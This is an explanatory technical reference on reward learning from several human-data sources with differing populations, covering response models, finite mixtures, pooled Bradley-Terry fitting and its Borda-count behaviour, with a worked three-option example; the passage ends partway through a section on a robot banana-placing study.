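# Learning a reward function with several modes from data sources whose populations differ

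## The problem: several sources, several populations, several rewards

A reward function scores what a robot or an AI system might do, giving higher scores to behaviour that someone wants more. In robotics it usually scores a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. For a language model it scores a response to a prompt. Engineers can seldom write such a function by hand, so they estimate it from human data, which is called reward learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version now standard for language models. People compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit a reward model that predicts their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn more predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Mistakes in the reward model can therefore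 affect the finished system's behaviour.

One such mistake comes from assuming that everyone who supplied data wanted the same thing. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that the usual model assumes all annotators have the same preference between any two responses. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and mixed in origin, with language models often making the judgments. A developer might have comparisons from paid annotators, rankings from volunteers and demonstrations by experts, and these groups may disagree.

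Four terms recur from here on. A source is a body of data collected in one way from one population. A mode is one of the distinct reward functions that together account for the data. A population is the people behind a source, described by the share of them who hold each mode. A multimodal reward is a set of reward functions with a weight on each, where a unimodal reward is a single function. (Elsewhere in machine learning "multimodal" refers to systems that handle images, sound and text together. That meaning plays no part here.)

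In one driving example, a car starts a left turn across traffic, and a truck hides an oncoming car until the last moment. An aggressive driver accelerates and clears the junction, while a timid driver brakes hard, and both avoid a crash. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, takes this scenario from earlier work in which imitation learning on a mixture of the two styles failed. Zhang, Sobol Mark and colleagues explain in *Meta reward learning; Multimodal rewards*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, that this approach fails because a car that looks for a policy close to both drivers has an accident.

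A reward function can be complicated without being multimodal. A single nonlinear reward function can score both accelerating and braking highly and everything in between badly, but it still ranks the two in a fixed order. Apart from noise, the data should therefore always favour the same one. With a multimodal reward, the same dataset can contain real preferences for either order, and Bıyık aims to recover both.

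A mode doesn't have to correspond to a person, either. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, note that a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. They therefore reject sorting the data by who supplied it, which would also leave too little data for each person. Sorting by hand-made labels is also hard, because there is no clear rule for which stretches of driving count as timid.

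### From rewards to answers

A dataset records people's choices and actions, but not the reward functions behind them. To infer a person's reward function from this data, a learner needs a response model, which assigns an assumed probability to each answer or demonstration given that reward function. Most of the literature on comparisons, rankings and demonstrations uses one of three response models.

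For a comparison between two options the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a different work from the survey of the same name, starts from a positive "strength" for each option and sets the chance of preferring one option to its share of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of the reward, the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

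$$P(a \succ b \mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{e^{\beta r(a)}+e^{\beta r(b)}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. Lower values of $\beta$ mean noisier answers. If a person's reward for $a$ exceeds their reward for $b$ by 2, they pick $a$ about 88% of the time with $\beta=1$, 73% with $\beta=0.5$, and 50% with $\beta=0$. Work on language models usually leaves $\beta$ out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

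*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this model to pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who wins. Participants could also call two clips equally good. If they said they could not compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out.

Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Liu and colleagues observe that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Because only differences in reward enter the formula, adding 5 to every option's reward leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal such a shift.

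The data also don't determine the scale of the reward. Since $\beta$ multiplies the reward, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates reward and rationality together, so it has to include a nonzero fixed term in its rationality function to make the two distinguishable from the data.

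For rankings, the Plackett-Luce model repeats the same kind of choice. The person picks a top option from the full list, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks again from what is left, until nothing remains:

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\succ\dots\succ a_K\mid r)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\beta r(a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{\beta r(a_k)}}.$$

With two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of six options carries much more information than a comparison, because it has 720 possible answers instead of two. Myers and colleagues had people rank videos of a robot placing a banana on a shelf. They chose rankings because pairwise comparisons alone can fail to separate the modes.

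The response model for a demonstration has the same shape. Write $\xi$ for the trajectory that the person demonstrates and $\Xi$ for the set of all trajectories they could have produced. The demonstrator picks by softmax of reward, meaning with probability proportional to its exponential:

$$P(\xi\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'\in\Xi}e^{\beta r(\xi')}}.$$

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to the goal behind it. The sum in the denominator covers every possible trajectory and is often too large to compute, so practical methods approximate it.

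The three formulas resemble each other because each models a person picking from a set of options, more or less in line with their reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a wide range of human behaviour fits this template. They derive the softmax by assuming that the person settles for a nearly optimal choice. Among all distributions whose expected reward falls short of the best by a given amount, the softmax has the greatest entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond that shortfall. A larger shortfall means a lower $\beta$.

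The template also needs a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over doing nothing. The grounding function maps "off" to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and maps doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to take. The learner can then treat that choice as a comparison of the two trajectories.

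### One likelihood for all the sources

With these parts the general problem fits on one line. The notation is this reference's own, though each piece has a precedent. Let $s$ stand for a source, $D_s$ for its data and $d_i$ for one item in it, such as a comparison, a ranking or a demonstration. Suppose there are $M$ modes with reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_M$. The probability of all the data is then

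$$P(\text{data})=\prod_{s}\ \prod_{i\in D_s}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_{s,m}\;P_s\big(d_i\mid r_m,\beta_s,C_i\big).$$

Here $\alpha_{s,m}$ is the mixing coefficient, the probability that an item from source $s$ came from mode $m$. These coefficients sum to 1 within each source. $P_s$ is the source's response model, $\beta_s$ is its rationality coefficient, and $C_i$ is the set of options behind item $i$. The formula describes a process in which a mode is first drawn with probability $\alpha_{s,m}$, and a person with that mode's reward then answers according to $P_s$. The learner sees the answer and the source, and must infer everything else. Myers and colleagues use the special case with one source and Plackett-Luce as the response model.

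Four things in the formula may change from source to source.

The response model $P_s$ differs between sources because a ranking and a demonstration are different acts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, and gives each its own set of options and grounding function.

The rationality coefficient $\beta_s$ differs between sources because some kinds of answer are harder to give well. Steering a robot arm with many joints takes more skill than saying which of two videos looks better. Bıyık therefore uses separate coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits the coefficient to human data for each type of feedback. It reports that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage the learned reward. It also finds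 that when people act very suboptimally, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations, even with the same $\beta$ for both.

The mixing coefficients $\alpha_{s,m}$ differ between sources because their populations differ. Myers and colleagues define a mixing coefficient as the share of the data that a mode supplied. This matches the share of people in that mode only if people in every mode contribute equally, so a minority whose members each contribute a lot of data can have a large $\alpha$.

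The options $C_i$ differ too, and a learner may not know them. Someone answering a comparison sees both options on the screen, but for a demonstration the learner has to assume what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong inference. Suppose a driver brakes because the car is too slow to clear the junction. A learner that wrongly assumes the driver could have accelerated through it will infer that the driver prefers to brake.

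The reward functions $r_m$, by contrast, do not depend on $s$. This assumes that populations hold the same few rewards in different proportions, so data from one source about mode 1 also help to interpret the other sources. If every source had its own rewards, there would be no benefit to combining them. The formula also draws a new mode for each item. Where the data record who gave which answers, a variant can draw the mode once per person and use it for all of that person's answers.

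### Four views of what to fit

The main views on combining sources differ in what they put into this likelihood, or in whether they trust it.

The simplest approach sets $M=1$, so there is one reward function, the mixing coefficients drop out, and all disagreement counts as noise. The plainest version is pooling, which merges the sources and fits the reward function as if all the data came from one person. A single reward function can also be fit with unequal weights on the training examples, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* does with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

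In a finite mixture, $M$ is small but larger than one. *MiCRo* (2025), a recent example for language models, assigns each preference pair to one of $K$ hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, and lets the subpopulation weights depend on the prompt. In the notation above, $\alpha$ would vary with the prompt as well as the source.

Another option is to drop the idea of a short list. If rewards vary continuously from person to person, the sum becomes an integral over reward parameters $\theta$, with a density $p_s(\theta)$ for each population in place of the mixing coefficients:

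$$P(d_i)=\int p_s(\theta)\;P_s\big(d_i\mid r_\theta,\beta_s,C_i\big)\,d\theta.$$

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach. Each type of person has its own reward function, from a population that the learner does not know in advance, and the learner infers a new person's reward from a few of their choices. The statistical idea is older than language-model training. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) placed separate priors over reward functions and the inverse temperature $\beta$, and estimated a reward for each of several tasks from demonstrations.

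The remaining view falls outside the formula because it allows that some $P_s$ may be wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods of two sources is the correct way to combine them when both response models hold. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what to do when at least one model fails and the sources yield conflicting reward functions. It proposes that the learner use a broader distribution over rewards and maximise expected reward under it. A broader distribution guards against a bad response model but gives less guidance on how to act.

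This broad belief and the density $p_s(\theta)$ both spread probability over many reward functions, but they mean different things. Under the continuous view, a weight of 0.3 on some region of rewards means that 30% of people have rewards in that region. Under the broad-belief view, it means that the learner assigns a 30% chance to the one intended reward lying there. A system therefore has reason to serve different people differently under the continuous view, and to hedge under the broad-belief view.

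### A running example

We can compare these views using an invented example small enough to work through by hand. It has two modes and three options, $x$, $y$ and $z$. For instance, an assistant could answer a question tersely ($x$), at length ($y$) or with something in between ($z$).

| Option | Reward in mode 1 | Reward in mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 0 |
| $y$ | 0 | 2 |
| $z$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |

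People in mode 1 like $x$ best, then $z$, then $y$. People in mode 2 have the reverse order. A system that chooses the middle option, $z$, gives everyone a passable result, unlike a compromise between accelerating and braking in the car example.

The data come from two sources. Source A holds comparisons from a population that is 80% mode 1 and 20% mode 2. Source B comes from a population that is 30% mode 1 and 70% mode 2. People within each population contribute equally, so these shares are also the mixing coefficients, with $\alpha_{A,1}=0.8$ and $\alpha_{B,1}=0.3$. The rationality coefficient is initially 1 in both sources. The learner knows each item's source, but not its mode, the shares or the rewards.

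If source B supplies comparisons, the two sources differ only in their populations. If it supplies demonstrations, each person in B produces one of the three options unprompted, so the response model and the set of options differ as well as the populations.

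## The view that one reward can serve all sources

The best argument for the single-reward view, $M=1$, is that each kind of feedback leaves gaps another kind can fill. Demonstrations reveal a lot about the routes a person takes but little about the places they avoid. Emergency stops show what a person finds unacceptable, but not what they would have preferred. If one reward lies behind all of this feedback, every new item from any source helps reduce the error in a single estimate. A mixture loses some of this benefit because it must divide the same data among several reward functions.

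Much of the disagreement in real datasets may also be noise. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open datasets of preference pairs for language models against an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice for only 70–80% of the pairs. The researchers suggest that some of the choices were arbitrary, or that the two answers were nearly identical. A second reward function fitted to such pairs would only capture noise. However, the independent reward model was itself trained on pooled preference data, so a mismatch could reflect either a careless label or a sincere minority preference.

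### Multiplying the evidence

Bayesian fusion is the most principled way to combine sources under this view. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the demonstrations, then by the likelihood of the comparisons, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$P(r\mid D_{\text{dem}},D_{\text{comp}})\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{\xi\in D_{\text{dem}}}P(\xi\mid r)\prod_{(a\succ b)\in D_{\text{comp}}}P(a\succ b\mid r).$$

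In the running example, suppose the learner knows that one person holds either the mode 1 or the mode 2 reward, and gives each a prior probability of 50%. The person demonstrates $x$. With $\beta=1$, someone in mode 1 demonstrates $x$ 63% of the time and someone in mode 2 only 8.5% of the time, so the probability of mode 1 rises to 88%. The same person then compares two options and picks $z$ over $x$. That answer has a probability of 31% in mode 1 and 77% in mode 2, so the probability of mode 1 falls to 75%.

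The response models determine how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, so nobody has to decide this separately. This is the method's main attraction, but the method also depends heavily on those models, because a wrong $\beta$ for one source gives that source too much or too little influence. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the answers are independent given the reward. The method is easy to extend, because any behaviour that fits the reward-rational choice template of Jeon and colleagues supplies another factor for the product.

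*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents an early version for robots. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the designers supply, so the robot learns only the weights. A person first gives a few demonstrations, which turn the prior into a rough belief about the weights. The robot then refines this belief by showing the person pairs of trajectories and asking which is better.

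One comparison gives at most one bit of information, so questions must be chosen with some care. An earlier method chose questions whose answers the robot could not predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method gives its highest score to a question with two identical options. They replace it with information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. This equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. A question about whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph scores low because the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart.

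Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come first. A set of demonstrations carries the same information whenever the person gives it, while a question asked afterward can target whatever the demonstrations left unclear. The argument is most convincing for a single question. For a series, the robot picks the best next question without planning ahead, and they concede that choosing by information gain is not guaranteed to come close to the best series. A final rule ends the session when the burden of answering the best available question would outweigh the information the robot would gain.

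Bıyık and colleagues tested the method in several simulated tasks and in two user studies with a seven-jointed robot arm. It learned more efficiently than methods with only one source of data, and people preferred using it. However, the demonstrations and comparisons come from the same person, and the robot learns that person's reward. A single shared reward is most plausible in this case, so the results don't show that one reward can also cover sources from different populations. Even one person's sources may disagree. Bıyık and colleagues cite a driving study which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

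LEOPARD, a later method by Brown, Ek and Mullins, accepts a wider range of inputs. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) reports that it learns from comparisons and demonstrations simultaneously and can also use rankings of demonstrations and demonstrations of failure. It outperformed standard baselines for learning from preferences and demonstrations. A plain demonstration likelihood would wrongly count failed attempts as something the person wanted.

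### Do more kinds of feedback help?

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested the complementarity argument by combining six kinds of feedback and checking whether the learned reward improved. It used ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. The researchers generated all the feedback by computer from a known reward, with datasets of about 10,000 items. They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaged the six predictions. In a second version, they gave less weight to the more uncertain models.

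In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the average matched the best single kind of feedback, but in Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it did no better than the typical single kind and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that a well-chosen subset beats all six together. The study also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well agents trained on it performed. In the Humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one.

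Averaging finished reward models is not the same as Bayesian fusion. Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so a model whose numbers happen to be large can dominate the average. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, therefore fit one reward to all the feedback at once. They use four kinds, each with its own likelihood:

- Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- Demonstrations follow a softmax at every step, in which the demonstrator favours actions with a higher expected long-run reward.
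- Ratings come from a hidden quality score plus noise, with learned cutpoints that divide the scale into grades. The grades need not be evenly spaced.
- Stops become more likely as an agent's mistakes pile up.

The model of stops is the least familiar of the four. Let $\Delta_t$ be how much worse the agent's action at step $t$ was than the best available action. If the supervisor has not yet intervened, the chance that they stop the agent at step $\tau$ is

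$$h(\tau)=1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\,\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stricter supervisor and a smaller $\rho$ means one who forgets old mistakes faster. A stop is therefore evidence that the recent actions were poor, and a long run without one is evidence that they were acceptable.

The exact posterior is impractical to compute except on small problems. Baur and colleagues instead train a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. Training favours rewards that make the feedback probable and penalises departures from the prior. On small grid worlds, this matched or beat a sampling method while using roughly a thirtieth of the computation. It also did much better than averaging separate models. On the "cliff" and "trap" grids, averaging scored 54.9 and 47.3, while the joint fit to all four kinds of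 feedback scored 100.0 and 95.3. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 100 means an approximately optimal policy trained on the true reward.

Those scores don't clearly show how much adding kinds of feedback helps. In the main experiment, each kind came with a set number of items, so the model that used all four also had more data. Baur and colleagues ran a second experiment that gave every combination the same total number of items, which was 256 for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and 64 for each of the other tasks. The table gives average scores from both experiments.

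| Environment | Best single kind, own allocation | All four, full data | Best single kind, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 |
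| CartPole | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

When the total amount of data is held equal, using all four kinds together no longer has an advantage. The grid results are noisy, with standard errors of around 10 points in many cells, but on the trap grid the four-way combination is clearly worse than comparisons alone. Some pairs did much better. Demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse grid, well above any single kind at the same total. Different kinds of data can therefore complement each other, but the benefit depends on which are combined, and dividing a small amount of data among all four can hurt performance. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *MAVRL* states that combining kinds reliably beat any single one, which is a stronger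 claim than these results support.

Another experiment supports the idea that a shared reward can tolerate noise. Baur and colleagues made one kind of feedback much noisier, or miscalibrated it, without giving the model that information. When comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, the four-way model kept at least 90% of its normal score on the cliff and sparse grids, while models that used only the faulty kind kept 22% to 79%. Faulty demonstrations, however, cut the four-way model's score to between 38% and 50% of normal.

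All the feedback in both studies came from simulated people with one true reward. The experiments therefore show what joint fitting can do when the single-reward view is correct, but not whether that view holds for real populations.

### Pooled preference data for language models

Engineers usually train reward models for language models on comparisons alone, but they pool these comparisons from many public datasets. One open mixture, Preference 700K, combines eight datasets.

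In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went much further, with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They first built up about a million pairs over eight rounds. Human annotators checked some of the labels under a strict protocol, and language models labelled other pairs using those human judgments as examples. In each round, the team searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. They then used two reward models to screen the remaining pairs, mostly by checking whether the recorded choice matched the models' predictions. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

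One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averages 79.3 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion, averages 73.8. This is the strongest practical evidence for pooling, because a single reward function, with careful curation, outperformed much larger models. However, the same model scores only 70.6 on the benchmark that uses real human choices, so one reward leaves many choices unexplained. The curation may also hide some disagreement, because a filter that favours pairs which existing reward models predict correctly removes mistakes but also tends to remove consistent minority preferences.

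Djuhera and colleagues also found that curation can matter more than size. They selected pairs from their five datasets for prompt quality, useful types of task and agreement with the independent reward model. Language models trained on the resulting mixture did better on key benchmarks than models trained on the best single dataset, although the mixture was 30% smaller.

An alternative to discarding data is to weight it. In October 2026, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* described a way to learn a weight for each training example from a small, trusted target dataset. The training loss becomes

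$$L^{w}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta),\qquad w_i\ge 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on example $z_i$. The procedure starts with every weight at 1 and trains the reward model. It then computes how a small change in each weight would have altered the trained model's loss on the target data. Examples that made the target loss worse lose weight, examples that helped gain weight, and the cycle repeats. To save computing, the researchers update the weights several times during a single training run. They can also predict an example's weight from its text, which lets them apply the rule to new data.

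Most of the training data were 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a platform that collects people's preferences between chatbot answers. One target dataset, Expert, held Arena comparisons on sophisticated, specialised prompts. Another, STEM, covered mathematics, science and coding, with labels from qualified annotators or automatic checks. On separate STEM test data, training without weights gave a loss of 0.6631, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every answer a probability of 50%. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.5572. In a separate comparison, weighting reached 0.578, while the best method for selecting a subset of examples reached 0.619. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

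A further experiment, which used 45,000 human comparisons and 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, bears on the claim that more data reduces error. Without weights, a reward model trained on both sources did no better than one trained on the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, which let the model discount data that didn't suit the target, training on both sources beat training on either one alone.

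However, weighting still produces a single reward function. It succeeds by moving that function toward the preferences in the target dataset, so whoever chooses that dataset also chooses which population's answers gain influence.

### What pooling learns from two populations

The running example shows what happens without such a target. Someone in mode 1 picks $x$ over $y$ 88.1% of the time, and someone in mode 2 does so 11.9% of the time. In source A, 80% of people are in mode 1, so people pick $x$ in $0.8\times 88.1\%+0.2\times 11.9\%=72.8\%$ of comparisons. In source B, 30% are in mode 1, so people pick $x$ in 34.8% of comparisons.

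Suppose an engineer pools equal numbers of these comparisons. The win rate for $x$ is then halfway between the two, at 53.8%. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to this one pair reproduces the win rate exactly, so the learned gap between $x$ and $y$ is

$$\hat r(x)-\hat r(y)=\ln\frac{0.538}{0.462}\approx 0.15.$$

If source A supplies nine comparisons for every one from B, the win rate rises to 69.0% and the gap to 0.80. If the ratio is reversed, the win rate falls to 38.6% and the gap to $-0.47$, so $y$ ranks above $x$. The order flips when A's share of the data drops below 40%. Each person's preferences are the same in both cases, and the reward changes only because the sources supply different shares of the data.

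The learned gap doesn't describe anyone in the example either. Everyone has a strong preference, with a gap of 2 in one direction or the other, but the pooled gap of 0.15 suggests a population that hardly cares. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.15 more precise.

Bayesian fusion with $M=1$ can also fail by becoming too confident. Suppose a learner considers only the two pure rewards, gives each a prior probability of 50%, and gets ten comparisons of $x$ and $y$ from source A. A typical result is seven votes for $x$ and three for $y$. Each vote for $x$ multiplies the odds on mode 1 by $e^2\approx 7.4$, and each vote for $y$ divides them by the same factor, so the four extra votes for $x$ leave odds of about 2,980 to 1. The learner is more than 99.9% sure that everyone is in mode 1, although a fifth of the population is in mode 2.

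The problem won't necessarily show up as poor fit. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, but the error can be small. When the sources are pooled equally, $z$ beats $x$ 51.6% of the time and $x$ beats $y$ 53.8% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that matched both rates would predict that $z$ beats $y$ 55.4% of the time. The true figure is 56.2%, and a difference of less than one percentage point would be easy to miss in a noisy dataset.

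### Why the pooled ranking follows Borda count

With several options, the pooled reward needs a more general description. It is tempting to assume that it approximates the average of people's rewards, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that it ranks options by Borda count instead. Borda count comes from voting theory, where each candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it. In the version used here, an option's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset:

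$$B(a)=\sum_b D(b)\,P(a\succ b),$$

where $D(b)$ is the share of the alternatives that are $b$, and $P(a\succ b)$ is the win rate over the whole pooled population.

The reason is short enough to give in full. Assume unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from $D$, and a reward model free to give each option any score. Raising $\hat r(a)$ raises the predicted number of wins for $a$. The fit is best when the predicted wins of each option equal its actual wins, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the likelihood. At the best fit, therefore,

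$$B(a)=\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)\quad\text{for every option } a.$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher learned reward. Shirali and colleagues prove the matching result for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

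In the running example, with the two other options as equally likely alternatives, the two rankings agree:

| Option | Average reward, equal pooling | Borda count, equal pooling | Average reward, nine to one for A | Borda count, nine to one for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1.1 | 51.1% | 1.5 | 63.3% |
| $y$ | 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.5 | 32.8% |
| $z$ | 1.2 | 53.9% | 1.2 | 53.9% |

Under both the Borda count and the average of the pooled answers, the compromise $z$ ranks first when the sources are pooled equally, and $x$ ranks first when they are pooled nine to one. The average therefore depends on dataset size as much as the Borda count does.

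Average reward and Borda count can rank options differently when some people care much more than others. If the mode 2 reward for $y$ rises from 2 to 8 in the same nine-to-one pool, the average reward of $y$ rises from 0.5 to 2.0, which puts it first. Its Borda count rises only from 32.8% to 38.1%, which leaves it last. People in mode 2 already chose $y$ most of the time, and a comparison doesn't let them express how much more they now want it.

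*Distributional Preference Learning* describes the same effect in general terms. Borda count converts each person's reward for an option into its rank among that person's rewards for the alternatives, then averages these ranks over people. If a person's rewards are roughly normally distributed, the conversion follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so very high and very low rewards count for less than they would if the rewards were averaged directly. In the paper's example, a pooled reward gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

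The two rankings always match when everyone has the same reward, because noise then affects how often an option wins but not the order. They nearly match when people differ but the reward gaps are all small. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, $\sigma(t)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac t4$, so averaging people's choice probabilities gives nearly the same order as averaging their rewards. Pooling is safest when people mostly agree or when nobody feels strongly. The accelerating and braking drivers from the start of this reference meet neither condition.

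Borda count has another property that makes it awkward as a goal, which is that it depends on the alternatives in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses:

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

$y_2$ has the highest average reward however the data are sampled. The pooled method ranks $y_2$ first when $y_3$ makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks $y_1$ first when $y_3$ makes up 4%, even though $y_3$ is nobody's first choice. This matters for merged datasets because their sources differ in which responses they sample as well as in their populations.

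Shirali and colleagues also show that pooling can favour mediocre options. In their example, one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each, so the pooled ranking puts it first.

To see whether this happens with real opinions, they used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning as three types, and estimated each group's rewards from its answers. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in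 how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The example doesn't show how common the problem is, because they selected the question and the respondents were answering a survey rather than comparing outputs.

A society might have good reasons to prefer a voting rule that departs from the average. But Borda count can also disappoint people who care about majorities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. This happens in the original running example when source A supplies 58% of the comparisons. In that case, $x$ beats $z$ by 50.2% to 49.8% and beats $y$ by 56.9% to 43.1%, but $z$ has a higher Borda count than $x$ and so a higher pooled reward.

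Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward, no matter how many are collected, because sets of individual rewards with different averages can produce identical data. Estimating the average therefore requires some information about who gave which answers.

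## A few distinct rewards learned from unlabelled rankings

Many datasets don't record who gave which answers. Supporters of the finite mixture argue that a learner can often do without this information if people's rewards fall into a few types, because each answer is also evidence about the type of person who gave it. In the running example, where equal pooling produced a gap of 0.15 between $x$ and $y$, a mixture with two modes can fit a gap of 2 in favour of $x$ in one mode and 2 in favour of $y$ in the other, and estimate how common each mode is.

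Disagreements often have only a few sides, such as going or waiting at the junction with the hidden car. A mixture lets one person switch type, as the timid driver does when in a hurry. A short list of rewards also needs relatively little data, because everyone of the same type contributes to the same estimate.

### The banana and the three shelves

Myers and colleagues turned this argument into a method for robots. In their example, a Fetch robot must put a banana on one of three shelves, and people can reasonably disagree about which is best. The middle shelf is for fruit but is already full, so the robot may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some room, but cooked meals usually go there. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds toys.

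Each mode's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_m(\xi)=\omega_m^\top\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of trajectory $\xi$ and $\omega_m$ holds the weights for mode $m$. The banana task has 13 features, which cover the shelf, the robot's speed, where it grips the banana, where on the shelf it puts the banana, and whether anything falls. Some quantities appear twice, once as a value $v$ between 0 and 1 and once as $v(1-v)$, which is largest at $v=0.5$. A weighted sum can therefore express a preference for medium speed.

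People rank sets of trajectories, and the learner isn't told which mode produced each ranking. It therefore averages the ranking's Plackett-Luce probability over the modes, weighted by the mixing coefficients. Each term in this average is the probability of the whole ranking under a single mode, which is why rankings help to separate the modes. In the running example, someone in mode 1 gives the ranking $x\succ z\succ y$ 48.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% for someone in mode 2, so the ranking favours mode 1 by about 18 to 1. A single comparison in which $x$ beats $y$ favours mode 1 by only 7.4 to 1.

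The learner needs a belief about all the weights and mixing coefficients together. Myers and colleagues start with a normal prior on the weights and a uniform prior on the mixing coefficients, and multiply these by the probability of each ranking seen so far. Nobody can compute the resulting posterior exactly, but it is easy to evaluate up to a constant factor at any one setting of the parameters, which is all the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm requires. The algorithm starts from some setting and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the posterior is higher at the new setting, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one. After many steps, the settings it visits approximate draws from the posterior.

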